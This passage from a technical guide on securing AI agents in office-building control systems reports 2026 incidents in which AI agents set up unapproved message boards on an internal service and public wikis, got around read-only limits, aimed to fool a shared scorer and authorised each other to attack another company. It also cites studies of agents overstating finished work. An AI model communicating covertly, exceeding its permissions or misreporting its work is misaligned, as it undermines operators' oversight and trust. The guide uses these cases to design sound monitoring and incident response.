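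Other parts of the account rely largely on what OpenAI said. The company limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour began in May, how training had contributed to it, or how well OpenAI responded. They spent six days at the company's offices, depended on it for data, and could not run the main model themselves.

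Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. This matters more for the report's account of the motives of the agents in the attack than for its count of messages.

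Outside critics doubted that such a review could be independent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who argues that organisations like METR need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting such reviews affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

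### Posts on public wikis

Another case became public on 4 September 2026. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter described more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), who discovered the edits, reports a total of about 18,000 posts. The totals probably differ because the agents used several sites.

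These agents had to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five, within time limits, and were not doing security tests. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them, but they found a way to write and used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions.

Von Arx and colleagues date the agents' first attempt to edit a public wiki to 11 May, one day before the first note in OpenAI's internal service. The first successful edit on DseWiki followed on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years, so hardly anyone was there to notice. But a moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents created backup pages in response.

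It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few in early July. Von Arx and colleagues take this as a sign that the company discovered the activity and ended it. Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before September. The company did not make it public. The researchers found the edits in late August, three months after the edits began, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

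The link to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the agents had given themselves names suggesting a connection with the company, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. It classed the case as misalignment, meaning an AI system did not act as the people running it intended, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

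OpenAI and the researchers agree that the wiki activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If so, agents began communicating without approval in at least two settings within the same month, which makes the behaviour hard to dismiss as a freak event. But both groups of agents came from one company and may have had similar training, so they are weaker evidence about other companies' agents. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also made improvised message boards. They refer to the *Incident Report* from AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, which discloses unapproved actions by agents during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

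Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, with some of the activity outside the dates in the first report. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found unapproved edits on its own wikis and believed OpenAI's agents had made them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the edits were not on pages that general readers see, and the foundation found them because it searched for them after the earlier reports. An unapproved edit doesn't prove that agents were communicating, so these later finds are weaker evidence than the posts on DseWiki.

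Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, warns in Scientific American that people have lumped together several AI incidents from 2026 that had different causes. His warning also applies to buildings. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents had to break through security controls, and most of what made the attack alarming has no counterpart in an office block. Agents need much less skill to leave a note where another agent will find it.

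### OpenAI's explanation

For some tasks, OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through a tool the company provides. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate. OpenAI thinks they carried over the habit from tasks where they were allowed to work together.

Unapproved communication often started when an agent left a note for its own later use or to test a system. Another agent would find the note, conclude that other agents were present, and start using the same place to communicate. When this helped agents complete their tasks, training reinforced it. In one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly level, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, rose sharply.

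Tasks that agents couldn't complete made the problem worse. The test behind the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to join the board.

This account is plausible and fits the dates, but OpenAI produced it from its own records after learning the outcome, and the outside reviewers were not asked to check it. The account also doesn't rule out other causes. The agents in the July tests wrongly believed that they all had to fool the same automated scorer, so they had a strong shared interest whatever their training had taught them.

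If OpenAI is right, an agent can start an unapproved channel without a hostile goal or any plan to deceive its operators. It may need only a task it can't finish and a place to write. Providing an approved channel would not necessarily prevent this, because the habit seems to have come from approved channels.

### Which of the conditions a building meets

OpenAI's internal service and the wiki had four things in common: many agents, a shared writable store (a place that several agents can both write to and read from), a reason to cooperate, and nobody responsible for reading what the agents wrote. The invented block meets some of these conditions better than others:

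| Condition | OpenAI's internal service | Public wikis | Invented office block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents | About 1,200 in July | Unknown number; about 18,000 posts | Two |
| Shared writable store | Open to agents in many separate tests | Open to anyone | Supervisory server, if both agents can write to it |
| Reason to cooperate | Tasks they couldn't complete; same scorer | Answers to timed questions | Weak, unless an agent gets stuck |
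| Nobody responsible for reading the contents | Some staff saw the board, but it went on for two months | Almost no human users | Likely, unless the owner appoints someone |

Two incidents at one company can't show that all four conditions are necessary. Two agents could in principle communicate just as 1,200 could, but it is much more likely that at least one agent will try when there are 1,200. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a message for others in any given month. The chance that at least one agent leaves a message that month is about 70% with 1,200 agents and 0.2% with two. With two, the other agent would still have to find the message and respond.

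Counting only the agents in the building may be misleading, though. If the energy agent's vendor serves 300 buildings with one agent each, and all 300 agents can write to the same data store in the vendor's cloud, the figure in this example rises to 26% a month. The owner of the invented block can't see that store and may not know whether it exists.

The second condition depends on choices the owner has already begun to make. Separate gateways and identities keep the agents' commands apart, but they don't stop the agents from communicating if both can read from and write to the same server. If the energy agent can write to the server and the maintenance agent can only read from it, messages can go in one direction at most, so the agents can't use it for a two-way exchange.

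The two agents have less reason to cooperate in a building than in OpenAI's tests, because they have different goals and no common score to improve. But an agent in a building can easily end up with an impossible job. "Keep the fourth floor at 22°C without using more energy" may be achievable in April but not in a July heatwave. An energy agent facing that target in July would have a use for the maintenance agent's permission to move valves.

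Most buildings probably meet the last condition. Kroll's consultants found little monitoring in the buildings they assessed, and facilities staff have no particular reason to read what one program writes for another. OpenAI's experience suggests that reading these messages is not enough alone. Its staff identified the message board in June, but nobody treated it as a reason to stop the test.

### How worried an owner should be

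The strongest reason for concern is that nobody may be able to see both sides of an exchange. OpenAI ran all the agents on its internal message board, so once it started looking, it could compare what each had written and read. In the invented block, each vendor has only its own agent's records, so a message from the energy agent could look like an ordinary entry to one vendor, and the maintenance agent's response like an ordinary job to the other.

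About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use at the time. A building agent may well run on a model that is at least as capable.

However, commercial products have safeguards that OpenAI left out of these tests. OpenAI reports that its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems in the same kind of test when they had the instructions and supporting software of its public product. This is encouraging, but the test measured break-ins rather than messages between agents. The result also comes from OpenAI's experiments with its own product, and a building vendor may use different instructions and software.

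An agent in a building also has narrower work than the agents in OpenAI's July tests, which could work on one hard problem for a very long time and had tools to explore their surroundings. A properly restricted energy agent gets readings, changes a few dozen set points and stops. It has little opportunity to discover another agent, let alone develop a shared project with it. None of the published accounts describes agents from different companies communicating with each other.

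Two agents that did want to communicate might also have easier ways to do it than through the building's systems, such as a public website or an online service that both use. This argument is weaker for a more secure building, where agents have fewer alternatives. OpenAI's agents used the internal service because it was one of the few things they could reach from their sandboxes. If the owner of the invented block divides its network well, that should close every other route, and the one server both agents still share becomes the obvious place to leave a message.

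In a block with two agents and short lists of permitted commands, the agents are unlikely to communicate through an unapproved channel. They are far more likely to disrupt each other through the equipment, so the owner should deal with that first. Unapproved communication would become a relatively greater concern if the owner added several more agents, gave them broader goals, or let them write freely to a shared server.

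### Precautions before the agents start

Most of the useful precautions are inexpensive and have other benefits. The owner can list in the inventory every place that both agents can read from and write to, and who is responsible for it. Often one agent won't need write access, and the owner can remove it. Any store that must remain shared should have a stated purpose, so that staff can recognise an entry that doesn't belong.

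Each agent also needs an acceptable way to fail, because an agent that has to keep trying until it succeeds has more reason to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible, and a building owner can apply the same idea. The energy agent's instructions should let it report that it can't meet a target, and a person should then decide whether to relax the target or accept the higher energy use.

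Agents shouldn't be able to give each other permission. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent held back because it recognised that its task didn't allow harm to another company's systems. According to OpenAI, a second agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated that message as authorisation. In the invented block, the gateways should accept approvals only from a person's own login. If the energy agent tells the maintenance agent that a valve test has been approved, the gateway will then still refuse the command.

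An approved route for messages between the agents would also help, mainly by reducing their conflicts over equipment. The maintenance agent only needs to report which equipment is under test and until when, and it can choose both from fixed lists. The energy agent can then leave that equipment alone. Free text would be more flexible, but it would be harder for staff to check and would let each agent send instructions to the other.

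Finally, the owner should ask each vendor what it knows about its agents' behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, together with reports on six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, but the framework is voluntary. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, as saying that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover incidents like these. The vendor of a building agent may also have bought its model from another company and know no more than the public does. The contract should therefore require the vendor to pass on any report of unapproved communication by its agents or by the model they run on, including reports from tests and from other customers' buildings.

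## Monitoring the agents and the network, and responding to trouble

A contract can require a vendor to report the problems it knows about, but the owner also has to detect problems that nobody has reported. The agents' own accounts are not enough for this, because language models often report work they haven't done.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems. They compared each final report with a record of what the agent had read. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Nobody had pressed the agents to hide anything, and every model had room for all the files. Agents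 that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that looked at every file.

Some jobs in running a building are similar to reviewing files. A maintenance agent that tests only nine of the 12 valves it has to test may still report that all 12 work.

Independent checks seem to reduce false claims that a job is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a job but the state of the system shows otherwise. In one set of tests, the rate was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44 to 52% where none could. The tasks also differed, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

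### Four records to keep

The owner needs records of the network traffic, the commands, the agents' own activity and the equipment's physical response.

The computer that recorded network traffic for the inventory can stay in place permanently. It only receives traffic, so an agent can't easily alter what it records. Serial BACnet cables and KNX lines need their own recorders, because some of their messages never reach a network switch. *A Network Intrusion Detection System for Building Automation and Control Systems* describes a monitoring design that could cover KNX, BACnet and Modbus, and tests a KNX version on a real installation. Where the traffic is encrypted, the owner has to rely on logs from the hub or gateway.

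The command log should record, for every write, the time, sender, point, old and new values, priority, result and the name of anyone who approved it. The two gateways can log the agents' commands, and the supervisory server can log the operators'. Controllers are a poor source, since HPAC Engineering's *Your Building Control Systems Have Been Hacked. Now What?* reports that most of them keep no logs. BACnet has an audit log, but Siemens' *Device Audit Logs* tells users to check that their device supports it and has enough storage. Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is* lists the capture of complete audit records as future work for the company's own BACnet software.

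The agent's own log should contain the request it received, the data it read, each tool call with its result, and the model version. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. This log is usually on the vendor's servers, so the contract should require the vendor to give the owner a copy at least once a day. The agent's stated reasons can help an investigator, but they don't prove why it acted.

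The gateway can make this log more reliable by reporting failures clearly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a value or a reason for withholding one in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that it had failed. If a temperature sensor doesn't respond, the gateway should therefore return an explicit error instead of a blank or the last known reading.

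A sensor or meter that the agent can't write to should measure the physical response. If the maintenance agent starts a fan, for example, the fan's electricity use should rise within a minute.

All four records need timestamps from the same clock, or nobody will be able to match them. They also need to be stored where neither the agents nor their vendors can change or delete anything. Commands take up so little space that the owner can keep them for several years. At 500 bytes each, 2,000 commands a day come to 365 megabytes a year. Keeping them that long is worthwhile because intruders may get in months before they act, as they probably did in Lviv. Full traffic recordings are much larger, and the owner may only be able to afford to store 60 days of them.

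### Comparing the records

The most important check is to compare what the agent reported with what the network and the equipment show:

1. Take every write command from the network recording.
2. Find the same command in the log of a gateway or the supervisory server, with the same point and value and a time within five seconds.
3. If an agent sent the command, find the matching tool call in the agent's log and the job that led to it.
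4. Read back the value in force at the controller, and check a sensor or meter for the expected change.
5. Take each action the agent claims in its report, and find the command behind it.

A simple program can do the first two steps every few minutes, and the others whenever the vendor's log arrives. It doesn't need a language model, and it is better without one, because fixed matching rules give the same answer each time. A person looks only at the mismatches:

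| In the agent's log | On the network | Change in the equipment | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A stronger command is in force, or the equipment is broken |
| Yes | No | No | The gateway refused the command, or the agent never sent it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unknown sender, a person's command or a missing log entry |
| No | No | Yes | Someone used a manual control or an unmonitored cable |

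The maintenance agent's three untested valves would appear in the second row. Without the fifth step, nobody would find out they were untested, because commands that were never sent leave no network traffic to investigate.

If staff can't explain a write from the logs, someone should investigate it the same day. The source address may be false, so the investigator should start from the switch port where the command entered the network. Most causes will be innocent, such as a technician's laptop or a contractor's forgotten program, but each should still lead to a correction in the inventory or the building. If the number of unexplained writes doesn't fall after the first few weeks, the staff are probably closing cases without solving them.

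### Reading what agents write into shared stores

The comparison covers commands to equipment, but agents also write notes, job records and schedules. The owner should assign one person to read a sample from each shared store every week and look for entries that don't fit the store's stated purpose, address another agent, or have no connection with any job. If the maintenance agent writes 40 notes a week and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all takes 20 minutes.

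The person who reads the agents' notes also needs the authority to suspend an agent. OpenAI's agents kept using their message board for weeks because nobody acted when it was noticed in late May. If a language model helps read the notes, it should have no tools that can send commands, since it could follow an instruction planted in a note.

### Detecting attacks in BACnet traffic

A flood of requests can disable a controller without a single write, so the comparison of writes would miss it. Anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual, might catch it.

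In July 2026, Manzella and Hastings tested five of them in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*. Their simulated building consisted of six programs on one computer: a central controller, an air handler, two units that supply air to rooms, a chiller and an attacker. Temperatures rose and fell with the time of day. The controller read its devices every 30 seconds during working hours and every 60 seconds at night, and sent many write commands at the start and end of the working day.

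Manzella and Hastings turned the traffic into data by extending CISA's free BACnet add-on for Zeek, an open-source program that produces readable logs from network recordings. The original add-on splits BACnet messages across four logs, with a command's addresses in one and its new value in another. The extended version puts everything in one log. An owner could also use it for the comparison of writes.

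The models learned from normal traffic alone and then had to pick out the messages belonging to six kinds of attack. The best on average was a One-Class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside it:

| Attack | Share of attack messages it caught | Share of flagged messages that were attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of read requests | 99.96% | 98.6% |
| Flood of discovery requests | 99.98% | 98.4% |
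| Survey of the network's devices | 99.4% | 92.6% |
| Tampering with settings | 93.0% | 68.0% |
| Sudden false reading | 95.1% | 65.1% |
| Replay of old readings | 87.3% | 56.2% |
| Average | 95.8% | 79.8% |

The detector was therefore good at detecting large volumes of traffic but much weaker at detecting the few well-chosen writes that could do the most harm. Another model, the isolation forest, did better on tampering but missed more than 99% of the messages in both floods, so an owner might need more than one detector. The result for sudden false readings is probably slightly overstated, because Manzella and Hastings used that attack to tune the models.

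The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate, the share of normal messages that set off an alarm. The last column of the table can't replace it, because the test data contained more attack traffic than a building normally sees. Where almost all the traffic is normal, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The One-Class SVM's setting allowed it to reject up to about 1% of its normal training messages. On a network with a million BACnet messages a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day.

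### What a simulation can't show

The simulated building had five devices and no failing sensors, forgotten programs, visiting contractors or heatwaves. These produce unusual traffic that isn't an attack, and a detector's false-alarm rate depends on how often they happen. The simulation also had no AI agents. An agent's normal traffic may change whenever its vendor updates the model, and a detector would then have to learn the new pattern.

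*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) suggests that detection rates in a simulation are a poor guide to those at a real site. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. In both cases, Blakely added disturbances, built in the same way, to recordings of normal operation. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the older statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances on the simulator. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and neural networks did worst.

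However, detectors that ranked high on the simulator also tended to rank high on the plant. If the same is true of buildings, an owner can use the BACnet study to choose which detector to try first, but not to predict how many attacks it will catch. The owner has to measure that on site, with recordings that cover at least a full week and preferably a winter and a summer.

### How many building networks anyone monitors

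There is little data on how common such monitoring is. The nearest figure comes from a survey of facility managers in the United States, Germany and China by Honeywell, which sells building security products. SDM, a security trade magazine, reports that 44% had a cybersecurity "solution" for their operational technology (OT) and 33% planned to buy OT security products in the next 12 to 18 months. Industrial Cyber's *Over a quarter of facility managers faced cyber security breaches* dates the survey to 2021. A "solution" could be just a firewall, so the share with monitoring was probably lower than 44%.

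Monitoring at industrial sites seems to have improved since then, but large gaps remain. SANS's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024) reports that the share of respondents using OT-specific monitoring rose from 33% in 2019 to 52% in 2024. In SANS's 2025 survey, only 12.6% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack, and the largest gaps were near the controllers. Dragos (2025), summarising the same survey, adds that sites detected about half of their incidents within 24 hours, though that figure excludes incidents that nobody has detected yet.

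### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the invented block's network carries 2,000 writes a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the normal ones. The staff then see 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one real event happens each year and the detector catches it 90% of the time, it raises on average 0.9 real alarms a year. There are then about 3,650 / 0.9 = 4,056 false alarms for each real one, so roughly one alarm in 4,000 is real.

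At 15 minutes each, the ten alarms would take two and a half hours a day to check. After months without a real one, the staff would probably start to dismiss them unread, and the detector's 90% would no longer mean much. For this reason, CISA advises owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real events, and the same comparison applies to any detector.

Fixed rules can remove most of this work. The owner has already decided which points each agent may write to and within what limits. A program can compare each write with that list and with the gateway's log, and clear the ones that match both. If 1,900 of the 2,000 daily writes match, the detector has to judge only the remaining 100:

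| | Detector checks every write | Fixed rules clear 1,900 first |
|---|---|---|
| Writes for the detector | 2,000 a day | 100 a day |
| False alarms | 10 a day | 1 every two days |
| Time spent on them | 2.5 hours a day | Under an hour a week |
| Real alarms | About 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 200 |

The last row applies only if the real event is among the 100 writes left over. If an intruder steals the energy agent's key and sends only permitted commands, they will all pass the rules. The gateway's limits on the whole building cover part of this gap. Some rule violations need no detector. If the maintenance agent's gateway tries to write to the boiler, the alarm should go straight to a person, because no normal job requires that write.

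Another way to cut false alarms is to wait for repeated signs of trouble. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a design for automatically cutting devices off a network, raises an alert only after three abnormal periods in a row. If each normal period had an independent 0.5% chance of looking abnormal, three in a row would look abnormal by chance once in 8 million times. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because a failing sensor keeps failing, so the benefit would be smaller. The method suits floods and network surveys, which last a while, but not writes, because a single write can do damage.

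### Who decides at night

In the invented block, the on-call engineer should have written authority to suspend either agent without asking the facilities manager or the vendor, because trying to reach them at 2 a.m. could delay the response. If the engineer doesn't answer an alarm within ten minutes, the security guard at the front desk follows a printed instruction and uses a labelled switch to disconnect both agents' gateways. Only the facilities manager can reconnect them.

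Giving junior staff this power makes sense because a mistaken suspension does little harm. The building runs on its local schedules until morning and loses some energy savings. Leaving a compromised agent connected overnight could do far more harm.

### The first hour

CISA wants response plans to cover both attacks on an AI system and failures of the system itself. At night, nobody will know which has happened, but the first steps are the same. If anyone might be in danger, the guard on duty should deal with that first.

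The engineer withdraws the agent's credentials by cancelling its key and closing its open connections, since cancelling a key doesn't always end a session that has already started. If it isn't clear which of the two agents is responsible, both should lose their credentials. The engineer then clears any commands the agent has left in the controllers, using the supervisory server rather than the gateway, which an intruder may control. The gateway should stay switched on but disconnected, because a restart could erase evidence in its memory.

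The equipment should now return to its local schedules. The engineer checks this on the screens. Because screens can be wrong, as they were in Lviv, the guard also walks round to confirm that the boiler's gauge is in its normal range, the smoke fan is in its normal state, the exit doors open and the lift comes when called.

Next, the engineer saves the logs, the traffic recording and the contents of every shared store, and stops any recorder from overwriting its oldest data. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* similarly recommends capturing short-lived network data before it disappears. Saving evidence can conflict with getting the heating back. HPAC Engineering describes a US Cyber Command procedure that requires the person in charge to approve any decision to skip saving evidence. In the invented block, the engineer could have standing permission to skip this step whenever people are at risk.

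The vendor needs to hear about the incident within the hour so it can preserve its own logs and check whether other customers have the same problem. If a product flaw is involved, the owner's message may start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The facilities manager contacts the authorities, which may include the police, the national cybersecurity agency and, if door records have leaked, the privacy regulator. Their phone numbers and deadlines vary by country, so they should be on paper in advance.

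### Reconnecting the agent

The agent should stay disconnected until somebody can explain what happened. HPAC Engineering recommends recording a system's normal state in advance, including its network layout, data flows and device settings, so that staff know what to restore. It also recommends a recovery kit, which for the invented block would hold offline copies of the controllers' settings, the KNX project file and key, the firewall rules, clean installation files for the gateways and a printed contact list.

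After restoring the equipment, the staff compare it with that record and replace every password and key the agent or its gateway held. The agent can then return with read-only access. If its recommendations look normal for a week, the facilities manager can restore its write access, one group of points at a time.

### A drill with a pass mark

In SANS's 2025 survey, only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for new threats. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that those who included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness, but Dragos' summary links the same figure to having a response plan. In either case, the figure is a correlation between survey answers, and better-prepared organisations may hold more exercises. Technicians and guards should still take part, because they will be in the building when something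 goes wrong.

For the drill, a tester connects an approved laptop one night and raises the set point of an empty meeting room by 0.5°C. The facilities manager knows the date, but the people on duty don't. No log explains the write, so it should set off an alarm. The block passes only if the staff meet every limit:

| Task | Who | Time after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the alarm | On-call engineer, or the guard after 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
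| Cut off both agents | Whoever answered | 20 minutes |
| Confirm that local schedules are running | On-call engineer | 30 minutes |
| Inspect the boiler, smoke fan, exit doors and lift | Guard | 45 minutes |
| Save all logs and recordings | On-call engineer | 60 minutes |
| Reach a person at each vendor | On-call engineer | 60 minutes |
| Identify the switch port the write came from | IT staff, using only the records | Noon the next day |

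The alarm must arrive within five minutes of the write. If the staff miss any limit, the owner fixes the cause and repeats the drill within a month. One drill a year should take place in cold weather, when a failed return to local schedules would matter most.

Smaller tests can show whether the 90% detection rate is realistic. The tester could make 20 harmless, unannounced writes over several months and count how many the staff notice. If they notice 18, the measured rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could be between about 68% and 99%.
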